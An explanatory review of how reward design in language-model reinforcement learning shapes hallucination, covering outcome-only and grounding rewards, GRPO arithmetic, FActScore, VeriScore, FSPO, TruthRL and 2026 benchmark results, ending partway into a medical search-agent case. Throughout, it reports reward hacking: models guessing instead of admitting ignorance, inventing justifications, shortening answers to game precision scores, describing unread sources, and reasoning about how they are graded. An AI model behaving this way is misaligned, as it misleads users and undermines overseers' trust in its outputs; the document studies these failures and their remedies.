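# Rewarding agreement with evidence: how reward design shapes whether language models assert unsupported facts

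## What a reward can and cannot see: correctness, support and the training loop

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing text. Most then add reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the usual reward is an outcome-only reward, which depends only on the end result. The model gets one point if its final answer matches a reference answer or passes a test, and nothing otherwise.

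Language models also hallucinate, meaning they state as fact things that are false or that the relevant evidence does not support. An outcome-only reward does not directly discourage hallucinations in the text around the final answer, because that text does not affect the score. Several research groups have therefore tried grounding rewards, which rise with the agreement between a model's claims and evidence such as retrieved documents, cited passages or customer records. These rewards also have loopholes, many of which come from how the scoring procedure judges agreement.

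### Correct answers and supported answers

Suppose someone asks a model whether daily low-dose aspirin prevents a first stroke in healthy older people. The reference answer is no, and a search tool places one study in the prompt. (Answering from retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* (Cloud, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial in which 19,114 older adults took either aspirin or a placebo, with a median follow-up of 4.7 years. In the trial, 195 people on aspirin and 203 on placebo had a first stroke. Ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked vessel, numbered 146 with aspirin and 166 with placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. Bleeding inside the skull was significantly more frequent with aspirin, by 38 percent.

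A model's answer can succeed or fail separately on correctness and grounding. It is correct if the final answer matches the reference answer, whatever the justification. A claim is grounded if the evidence supports it.

| | The study supports the stated facts | The study does not support the stated facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer correct** | "No. First strokes were about as common with aspirin (195) as with placebo (203)." | "No. Aspirin stops acting on the blood after the age of 70." |
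| **Final answer wrong** | "Yes. There were 146 ischaemic strokes with aspirin and 166 with placebo." | "Yes. Aspirin halved the number of strokes." |

An outcome-only reward does not penalise the invented justification in the correct answer. A reader of that answer comes away with the right conclusion but also a false belief about ageing and aspirin, which may do harm when the next question is about a patient who has already had a stroke. In the wrong answer with the true figures, both numbers are in the study but the "yes" does not follow from them, so a grounding reward catches the mistake only if it checks the conclusion as well as the figures. A wrong answer can also have full support when the retrieved source is mistaken.

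Unsupported claims can contradict the evidence or go beyond it. "Aspirin halved the number of strokes" contradicts the study, while the claim about ageing goes beyond it, since the study neither supports nor refutes that claim. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, makes a related distinction. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as a statement that is inconsistent with the supplied text, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data and that the supplied text can neither support nor refute. The two categories are not sharply separated, because the intrinsic one also includes statements that the supplied text merely fails to support.

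Bang and colleagues judge an answer against the information the model had access to, which can differ from the truth. In one of their examples, the prompt contains a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the model, asked what the document says, answers Paris. Paris did host the Games, but the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In another example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is out of date, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the information available to the model.

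In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a practical test for support: a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The reader may do some reasoning. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music* supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out. The test deliberately leaves open whether P is reliable, which they treat as a separate judgement about the quality of the source, so the statement that the Olympics took place on Mars passes if P says they did.

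### How training turns scores into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns probabilities to possible answers, so sampling repeatedly on the same question can yield different answers. Each round of training samples a group of answers to a question from the current policy, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, and adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less probable. The next round uses the updated policy.

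The studies of grounding rewards mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. For a group of n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO replaces that model with the average of the group, which makes training much cheaper.

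Two brakes keep the policy from lurching. The algorithm clips each update, so that a token gains nothing from having its probability pushed beyond a set ratio in a single step. The other brake is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions), which charges the policy for drifting away from its behaviour before training. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the resulting goal as maximizing the expected value of

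$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the question, y the answer, π_θ the policy, π_ref the reference model and β the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. β varies considerably between training recipes. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for their larger model.

Now let the four aspirin answers be one group. An outcome-only reward gives the two correct answers one point each and the two wrong answers nothing. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5 (dividing by four, the size of the group). Adding one more point for a supported justification changes the picture:

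| Answer | Outcome-only reward | Advantage | Reward with a point for support | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, supported | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Correct, invented justification | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, true figures | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, invented justification | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Under the outcome-only reward, training reinforces the invented justification exactly as strongly as the supported one. In outcome-supervised GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the invented sentence about ageing along with the word "no".

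With a full point for support, training neither reinforces nor penalises the correct answer with the invented justification, but this depends on the weights. If support earned half a point, the rewards would be 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and that answer would again have a positive advantage, of about 0.45. A grounding reward can favour supported answers only if the policy sometimes writes them. If the policy had produced only invented justifications, two with the right conclusion and two with the wrong one, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0 and 0, and training would have reinforced the first two as strongly as it would without the point for support.

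Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one answer in 64 earns a point and the rest earn zero, its advantage is √63, or about 7.9. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess on a hard question very strongly. This adds to the simpler incentive to guess that exists whenever a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance.

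*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards, describes the shortcut this leaves open, which is to guess or recall the answer and then compose a plausible justification. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in mathematics. They used a language model to look for unreliable reasoning, such as guessing or skipped steps, in three other models' solutions, and found it in 20 to 40 percent of those with a correct final answer. When they trained one model with an outcome-only reward, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed near 30 percent. Treating flawed solutions as failures slowed the gains at first, apparently because a weak model learns something from reaching the right answer by a bad route, but it led to higher scores on a competition exam by the end. The percentages do not carry over to factual claims, because the flaws were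 logical and a model judged them. But an outcome-only reward would still give a correct guess the same credit as a correct claim supported by evidence.

### Scoring support automatically

Training requires a score for every sampled answer, and there are far too many answers for people to read, so an automatic system called a checker judges whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. Many checkers estimate whether a passage entails a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A typical entailment checker takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Given the aspirin study, a good checker would label "ischaemic strokes numbered 146 with aspirin" as entailed, "aspirin halved the number of strokes" as contradicted, and the claim about ageing as open. A general-purpose language model can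 do the same job if the prompt contains the passage, the claim and the question "True or False?".

A long answer can rarely be judged as simply supported or unsupported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40 percent of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Its method splits the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, retrieves Wikipedia passages about each fact, and asks a language model whether the passages support it. The score, a measure of factual precision, is the share of these facts that the checker finds supported. When human annotators did the checking, ChatGPT scored 58 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71 percent. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally, and that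 the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the approach to a wider range of questions. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. It sends each claim to Google Search as a query, and a language model judges the claim against as many as ten results. The final score also takes length into account. With S supported claims out of T, and a target number K for the type of question, precision is P = S/T, recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is

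$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With K set at ten, an answer whose only claim is correct has perfect precision but scores only 0.18, while an answer with ten supported claims out of twelve scores 0.91.

Errors can occur at every stage. Splitting may leave a claim without a clear subject, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", where the checker cannot identify the actor. It may also lose the connection between facts. Song and colleagues cite a sentence claiming that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation does not show that one solidified the other. The wrong aspirin answer goes undetected for the same reason, since each of its figures passes the check and only the inference from them is wrong.

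Retrieval brings a different problem, because search results are often inconclusive. Human annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that 55 percent were supported, just under 3 percent were contradicted, and the remaining 42 percent were neither. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score often means that the search found too little, and an obscure but true claim can score as badly as a fabricated one. Penalizing only contradicted claims avoids that unfairness but lets many fabricated claims through.

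The checker can also misjudge good evidence. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, used as a checker, erred mostly by passing unsupported facts. Their best automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones when averaged over a set of biographies, but individual verdicts were less dependable. Averages may be good enough for ranking models, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But a training algorithm uses the score of each answer, so it will reinforce whatever kind of sentence the checker tends to pass by mistake. Finally, the source may be wrong. Of 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, one traced back to a contradiction within Wikipedia.

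According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, taking roughly 100 seconds, to check a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims. At 64 answers per question, checking them one after another would take nearly two hours. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran the calls in parallel and cut the time per answer to under five seconds, which made the method usable inside a training loop.

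### Reward hacking

When a training score stands in for what developers want, a policy can raise the score without the improvement it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, a stricter one in which pursuing the stand-in (the proxy) leads to poor performance on the true objective. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and a policy can learn nothing from a constant reward. The theorem rules out a useful proxy that is safe under every policy, but it doesn't imply that any particular training run will go wrong, especially one that a KL penalty holds close to its starting point.

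The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the way a reward compresses many qualities of an answer into one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. Grounding rewards also lose information this way. If the reward measures only factual precision, the reply "The trial enrolled 19,114 people" gets the maximum score on the patient's aspirin question without answering it. In 2023, when FActScore was used mainly to compare finished models, Min and colleagues warned that a model could raise its score by stating fewer facts or declining to answer.

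The form of training partly determines how exposed a checker is to such tactics. Offline preference training, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse answers collected before training starts. Online training, such as GRPO, keeps sampling and scoring new answers from the policy as it changes, so it can lead the policy to produce kinds of text on which nobody has tested the checker. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used existing factuality scores directly as online rewards, their models learned to give less detailed and less relevant answers.

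## Reasoning models trained on final answers alone

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers have built such models largely by training them on mathematics and programming problems with outcome-only rewards, which depend only on the final answer. The models' scores in those subjects rose sharply, but several groups have since reported that, as a side effect, the trained models state false or unsupported things more often or stop admitting that they do not know. The incentives created by outcome-only rewards give a reason to expect this.

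### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student's best answer has probability p of being right, writing it down scores p points on average and leaving a blank scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that knows nothing about a stranger's birthday still scores 1/365 of a point, on average, by naming a day. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

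"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. Its argument that such scoring encourages guessing also applies to training with an outcome-only reward, which scores answers in the same way. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a hard question: six are "I don't know", one is a wrong guess and one is a lucky guess. If only the lucky guess earns a point, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives each of the other seven −0.38, so training discourages each "I don't know" as much as the wrong guess.

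The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1−t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for answering at four levels of confidence. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

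| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Search tools do not remove the incentive. If a search turns up nothing useful, a model under right-or-wrong grading still does better by guessing.

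Language models hallucinate even before reinforcement learning, though. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model fitted to error-free text will make some errors, because some facts follow no pattern that it could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong before any reinforcement learning starts. They claim that right-or-wrong scoring in later training makes such errors persist. This claim concerns what an ideal test-taker would do, so experiments are needed to test whether real training runs push models in that direction.

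### Comparing reasoning models with their relatives

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compares six pairs of models on three tests. Each pair has an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model from the same family. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and a language model judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA works the same way, with 450 questions in Chinese. In HaluEval-QA, the model is given a question with two candidate answers and has to pick the correct one. The reasoning model did worse in all six pairs. The first three rows below are from those pairs, and the last is from a larger set of scores in the same paper. Higher scores are better.

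| Chat model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Long answers show a similar gap. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the Meta group that sped up VeriScore for use in training, found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average factual precision of 38.3, compared with 51.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7, compared with 55.0 for DeepSeek-V3.

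These differences are large, but they don't show that the reward caused them. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same pretrained model, but the data and stages of their later training differed as well as the reward. The problem is worse for four of Li and Ng's six pairs, in which the reasoning model is "distilled", meaning that its developers fine-tuned it to imitate about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 and never applied reinforcement learning to it. These models have the steepest falls in the table, so those falls may reflect small models copying a long-winded style more than the effect of outcome-only rewards.

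In the last row, by contrast, o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, beat GPT-4o on all three tests. OpenAI has not published enough about either model to explain the difference, but training a model to reason evidently does not always lead to R1's result.

HaluEval-QA is also a somewhat doubtful measure of hallucination. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6, but a model that merely lacked the facts could guess and score about 50. The low score suggests that many of its responses ended without a usable choice. Li and Ng manually reviewed 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from a mistaken intermediate step. The next most common kind was sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. In other cases, R1 found material for the right answer but then reasoned its way to a wrong one. A few responses were incomplete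 or did not match the expected format. Only the mistaken intermediate steps clearly fit the idea that a model invents facts as it reasons.

### The same models before and after training

A cleaner test compares the same model before and after training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each with PPO and an outcome-only reward on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

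They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions and counted how often the models declined to answer. UMWP contains math word problems that people had marked as unanswerable. SelfAware has 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The third set came from their own dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), for which OpenAI's o3-mini altered competition problems by deleting a condition, making it vague or introducing a contradiction.

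Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of the UMWP problems before training and 8 percent after. The final refusal rate was 9 percent or less in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set. In one example, someone erases one number from a list of consecutive integers, and the puzzle gives the average of the rest. The original puzzle starts the list at 1, but the altered version omits this, which leaves many possible answers. The trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was otherwise competent, but the figure of 18 was a hallucination because nothing in the problem supports it.

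This result fits the guessing argument well, since the training problems all had answers and admitting ignorance never earned a point. It does not establish the broader claim that outcome-only training makes models invent facts. Shi and colleagues measured how often models refused impossible questions, which most of these models seldom did even before training, and they did not run the same training with a different reward for comparison.

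Their remedy kept the right-or-wrong scoring but replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Refusal on the SUM test set rose from 1 to 73 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2 to 90 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On SelfAware, which is unrelated to mathematics, the same two models reached 94 and 99 percent. The smallest model's refusal rate on the SUM set rose only from 0 to 1 percent, and it did not learn to decline until 30 percent of the training problems were unanswerable.

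The training also made the models less accurate on problems that do have answers. Most losses were between zero and five percentage points, but three of the four models lost seven to ten points on the 40 problems of a 2023 American competition. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 percent. Faulty training data may explain part of the decline, because two of the authors checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and about 13 percent failed.

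Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The SelfAware scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because every SelfAware question counted is unanswerable and the accuracy tests were all mathematical. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100 percent on SelfAware without losing any accuracy on the math tests.

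### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng give a different account of why outcome-only training goes wrong, based on the mathematics of the learning process. They consider a model that answers correctly with probability p and is trained with the simplest form of policy gradient, in which each sampled answer changes the model's weights in proportion to its reward.

The first cause Li and Ng give is noise in the training updates. A wrong answer earns zero and contributes nothing to the update, while a correct answer contributes an amount g. If the model is right with probability p, the average contribution is p·g and its variance is p(1−p)g². As p falls toward zero, the variance shrinks, but the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, √((1−p)/p), grows. This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. Li and Ng describe the variance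 as extremely high when p is small, which is true only relative to the average. In GRPO, the same problem leaves many questions with no training signal. With eight samples per question and a one percent success rate, about 92 percent of groups contain no correct answer, so all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

The second cause Li and Ng give is randomness. To find the rare answers that earn a reward, the policy has to keep trying varied ones, so its entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers) must stay above some minimum. More varied answers include more false ones. The claim that entropy must stay high is closer to an assumption than a derivation. Li and Ng show that a policy that keeps exploring has high entropy, but nothing in the GRPO objective they use forces a policy to keep exploring.

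The remaining cause is that training can get stuck. If a policy always gives the same wrong answer, every sample earns zero reward, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the policy. Li and Ng call such states spurious local optima. A model can therefore remain confidently wrong through any amount of outcome-only training.

Together, these results explain why outcome-only training is slow and unreliable on hard questions, and why it may fail to correct a false belief. They do less to explain why a model would become less truthful than it was. The guessing argument explains that more directly, because it identifies a behaviour that the reward favours.

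### Checking each reasoning step

Whatever the cause, an outcome-only reward ignores the sentences in between, and Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), scores them. It applies to questions that come with evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. FSPO splits the model's reasoning into N sentences and has a checker compare each sentence z with the evidence. The sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence leaves it open. The reward for a whole answer y is

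$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage A for each answer, as usual.

FSPO also uses the sentence scores to adjust the advantage within an answer. It flips the sign where necessary so that tokens in an entailed sentence always get a positive advantage and tokens in a contradicted sentence always get a negative one. Suppose an answer about aspirin reaches the right conclusion and quotes the trial's stroke counts correctly, but also says that aspirin reduced bleeding inside the skull, which the trial contradicts. If the answer as a whole has an advantage of +0.5, the sentence with the stroke counts keeps +0.5 and the sentence about bleeding gets −0.5. If the answer's advantage were −0.5 instead, the sentence with the stroke counts would still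 get +0.5.

Sentences that score 0 keep the advantage of the whole answer. Li and Ng want this for filler such as "Wait", which no evidence could support, but it also shelters inventions that the evidence does not address. Here is what FSPO would do with the four aspirin answers, treating the justification in each as one reasoning step:

| Answer | Answer reward | Step score | Total | Advantage |
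|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, supported | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.15 |
| Correct, invented claim about ageing | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.23 |
| Wrong, true figures | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.23 |
| Wrong, "halved the number of strokes" | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.61 |

The invented claim about ageing still has a positive advantage, so training on this group would make it slightly more likely. FSPO favours the supported answer far more strongly, which may be enough to suppress the invented claim over many rounds, but it penalises contradicting the evidence most heavily.

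Li and Ng trained three open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and on about 8,000 mathematics problems scored by final answer only. They used HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector from Vectara, as the checker. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's score from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA, from 39.5 to 52.0 on HalluQA, and from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval-QA. Its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 35.7 to 75.5 percent. The Llama model improved from 26.4 to 41.1 on TruthfulQA and from 12.2 to 42.0 on HalluQA.

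Those figures compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they mix the effect of the step scores with the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Li and Ng separated the two by removing parts of the method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data with the answer reward alone, and again with the combined reward but without the sign changes. FSPO scored higher than both versions throughout training on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. It also helped when they replaced GRPO with another algorithm, Reinforce++. Its responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, so the model had not raised its scores just by writing less.

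HaluEval-QA scores improved as the number of Wikipedia questions in the training data grew from 1,000 to 2,000, but 4,000 and 8,000 questions gave mediocre results. With 8,000, mathematics scores dropped too. Li and Ng suggest that the extra factual questions interfere with mathematical skill, but this would not explain why HaluEval-QA scores stopped improving.

The ablation is the best evidence here that scoring the steps adds something to scoring the answer. But HaluEval-QA only tests whether a model can pick the correct one of two answers, and a model might get better at that while still writing unsupported sentences. A model trained with FSPO can also still get stuck on a confident wrong answer. FSPO helps if the sampled answers differ in how well the evidence supports them, but a policy that writes the same text every time gets the same reward every time, so every advantage is zero and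 changing its sign has no effect.

### Charging for wrong answers instead

Another remedy requires no evidence. It keeps the reference answer but penalizes wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for benchmarks. TruthRL, a training method from 2025, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the earlier group of eight, with one lucky guess, one wrong guess and six admissions of ignorance, the advantages become +2, −2 and 0. Training no longer makes the admissions less likely, and guessing earns more than abstaining on average only if the model is right more than half the time.

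That fixed threshold of one half is a limitation because people need different levels of confidence. A doctor may want an answer only at 95 percent, while someone brainstorming may accept 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it adapts to any stated threshold t, answering when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning makes this the goal of training.

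The mathematics turns out to be familiar. Suppose that training draws t at random between 0 and 1, and that the model states a confidence q and answers whenever q is above t. Multiply the scores by 1−t to keep them bounded, so that a correct answer earns 1−t and a wrong one costs t. Averaged over all thresholds, the model's reward is

$$yq - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,y - (y-q)^2\,\right]$$

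where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term (y−q)² is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. A model with a true chance p of being right gets the highest expected reward by reporting q = p, so under this reward honesty about uncertainty is the best policy.

Penalizing errors can also keep a weak model from learning. If the model has less than a 50% chance of answering each question in some field correctly, it maximizes TruthRL's reward by never answering there, and then it no longer samples the correct answers from which it could learn. Shi and colleagues saw a related drawback when training on many unanswerable problems reduced accuracy.

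The more basic limit is that all these rewards depend only on the final answer and the stated confidence. The correct aspirin answer with the invented claim about ageing therefore still earns the full point, however high the penalty for errors, and a model that is rightly certain of the "no" risks nothing by inventing the reason. Penalising errors can teach a model when to withhold its conclusion, but checking whether the rest of what it wrote is true requires some comparison with evidence.

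### Frontier models in 2026

Two benchmarks show how much deployed models have improved on each half of the problem. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, which is the same scoring that TruthRL uses. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

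The leading models reached their scores in quite different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly and declined or partially answered only about 10 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has what Artificial Analysis call a hallucination rate of 11 percent, meaning that it gave a wrong answer in 11 percent of the cases where it did not give a correct one. Together with its net score, this implies that it got roughly 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first because the net score subtracts wrong answers, whereas Fable 5.1 would rank first on accuracy alone. A model can also decline more often than the net score rewards. Another Gemini model, Argon, has a hallucination rate of just 4 percent but is not among the top three by net score, which means that it answered fewer than half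 the questions correctly.

AA-Omniscience grades answers but not their justifications. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests justifications using 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two further questions in the same conversation. Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then looks for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind the benchmark SimpleQA but stated that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

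In February 2026 the best system in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated at an average rate of 30.2 percent, against 60.0 percent without search. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode managed 38.2 percent with search and 53.8 without. Both models have since had successors, so these figures are likely to overstate current rates. The make-up of the errors is more interesting. For the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the source itself was missing or wrong. Subtracting that from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

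| Model, research questions | Source missing or wrong | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search eliminated most of the bad references, but for GPT-5.2 it barely reduced unsupported claims attached to good ones. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages, which it could read. A model can therefore find a suitable paper, fail to read it, and describe its contents anyway. A reward that checked only whether a citation exists would miss most of these errors.

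The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with two human annotators about whether a claim was supported 87.9 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. This disagreement makes the exact rates somewhat uncertain, but it cannot explain gaps of twenty points or more.

HalluHard's results also cast some doubt on the idea that reasoning itself causes hallucination. Turning on the reasoning mode lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8 to 64.8 percent for GPT-5 and from 58.8 to 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2, and made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. These comparisons concern how long a model thinks before answering, and provide little evidence about the effect of the reward used to train it. But they suggest that the reward and the training data are likelier causes of the early 2025 results than long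 reasoning itself.

Laboratories' own publications provide uneven evidence on this. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, but the paper recommends changes to benchmarks and does not describe how OpenAI rewards its models during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade or reward it. Such a model could work out that guessing is rewarded more than admitting ignorance. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists the company's test results, including those for a set of deliberately hard questions in twelve languages, on which the model was wrong 12.1 percent of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2 percent of the time. Penalizing errors would ideally produce this behaviour, but a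 grounding reward or different training data could also produce it, and the test results don't show which of them Anthropic used.

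## A medical search agent that invented its citations

In the HalluHard tests, web search removed most of the bad references but left many claims that the cited sources did not support. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied how training can produce such claims. They trained a medical search agent in three ways, two of which differed only in the reward, and measured the effect on its citations.

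### Accuracy rose while support fell

The agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers exam-style medical questions. It writes down what evidence it needs and sends a query to one of three tools. One tool searches clinical guidelines and drug labels, another searches a database of medical relationships, and the third searches abstracts of research papers. The tool returns a numbered passage, and the agent reasons about it and either searches again or stops. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every factual sentence is supposed to cite the passage that supports it, and gives its answer.

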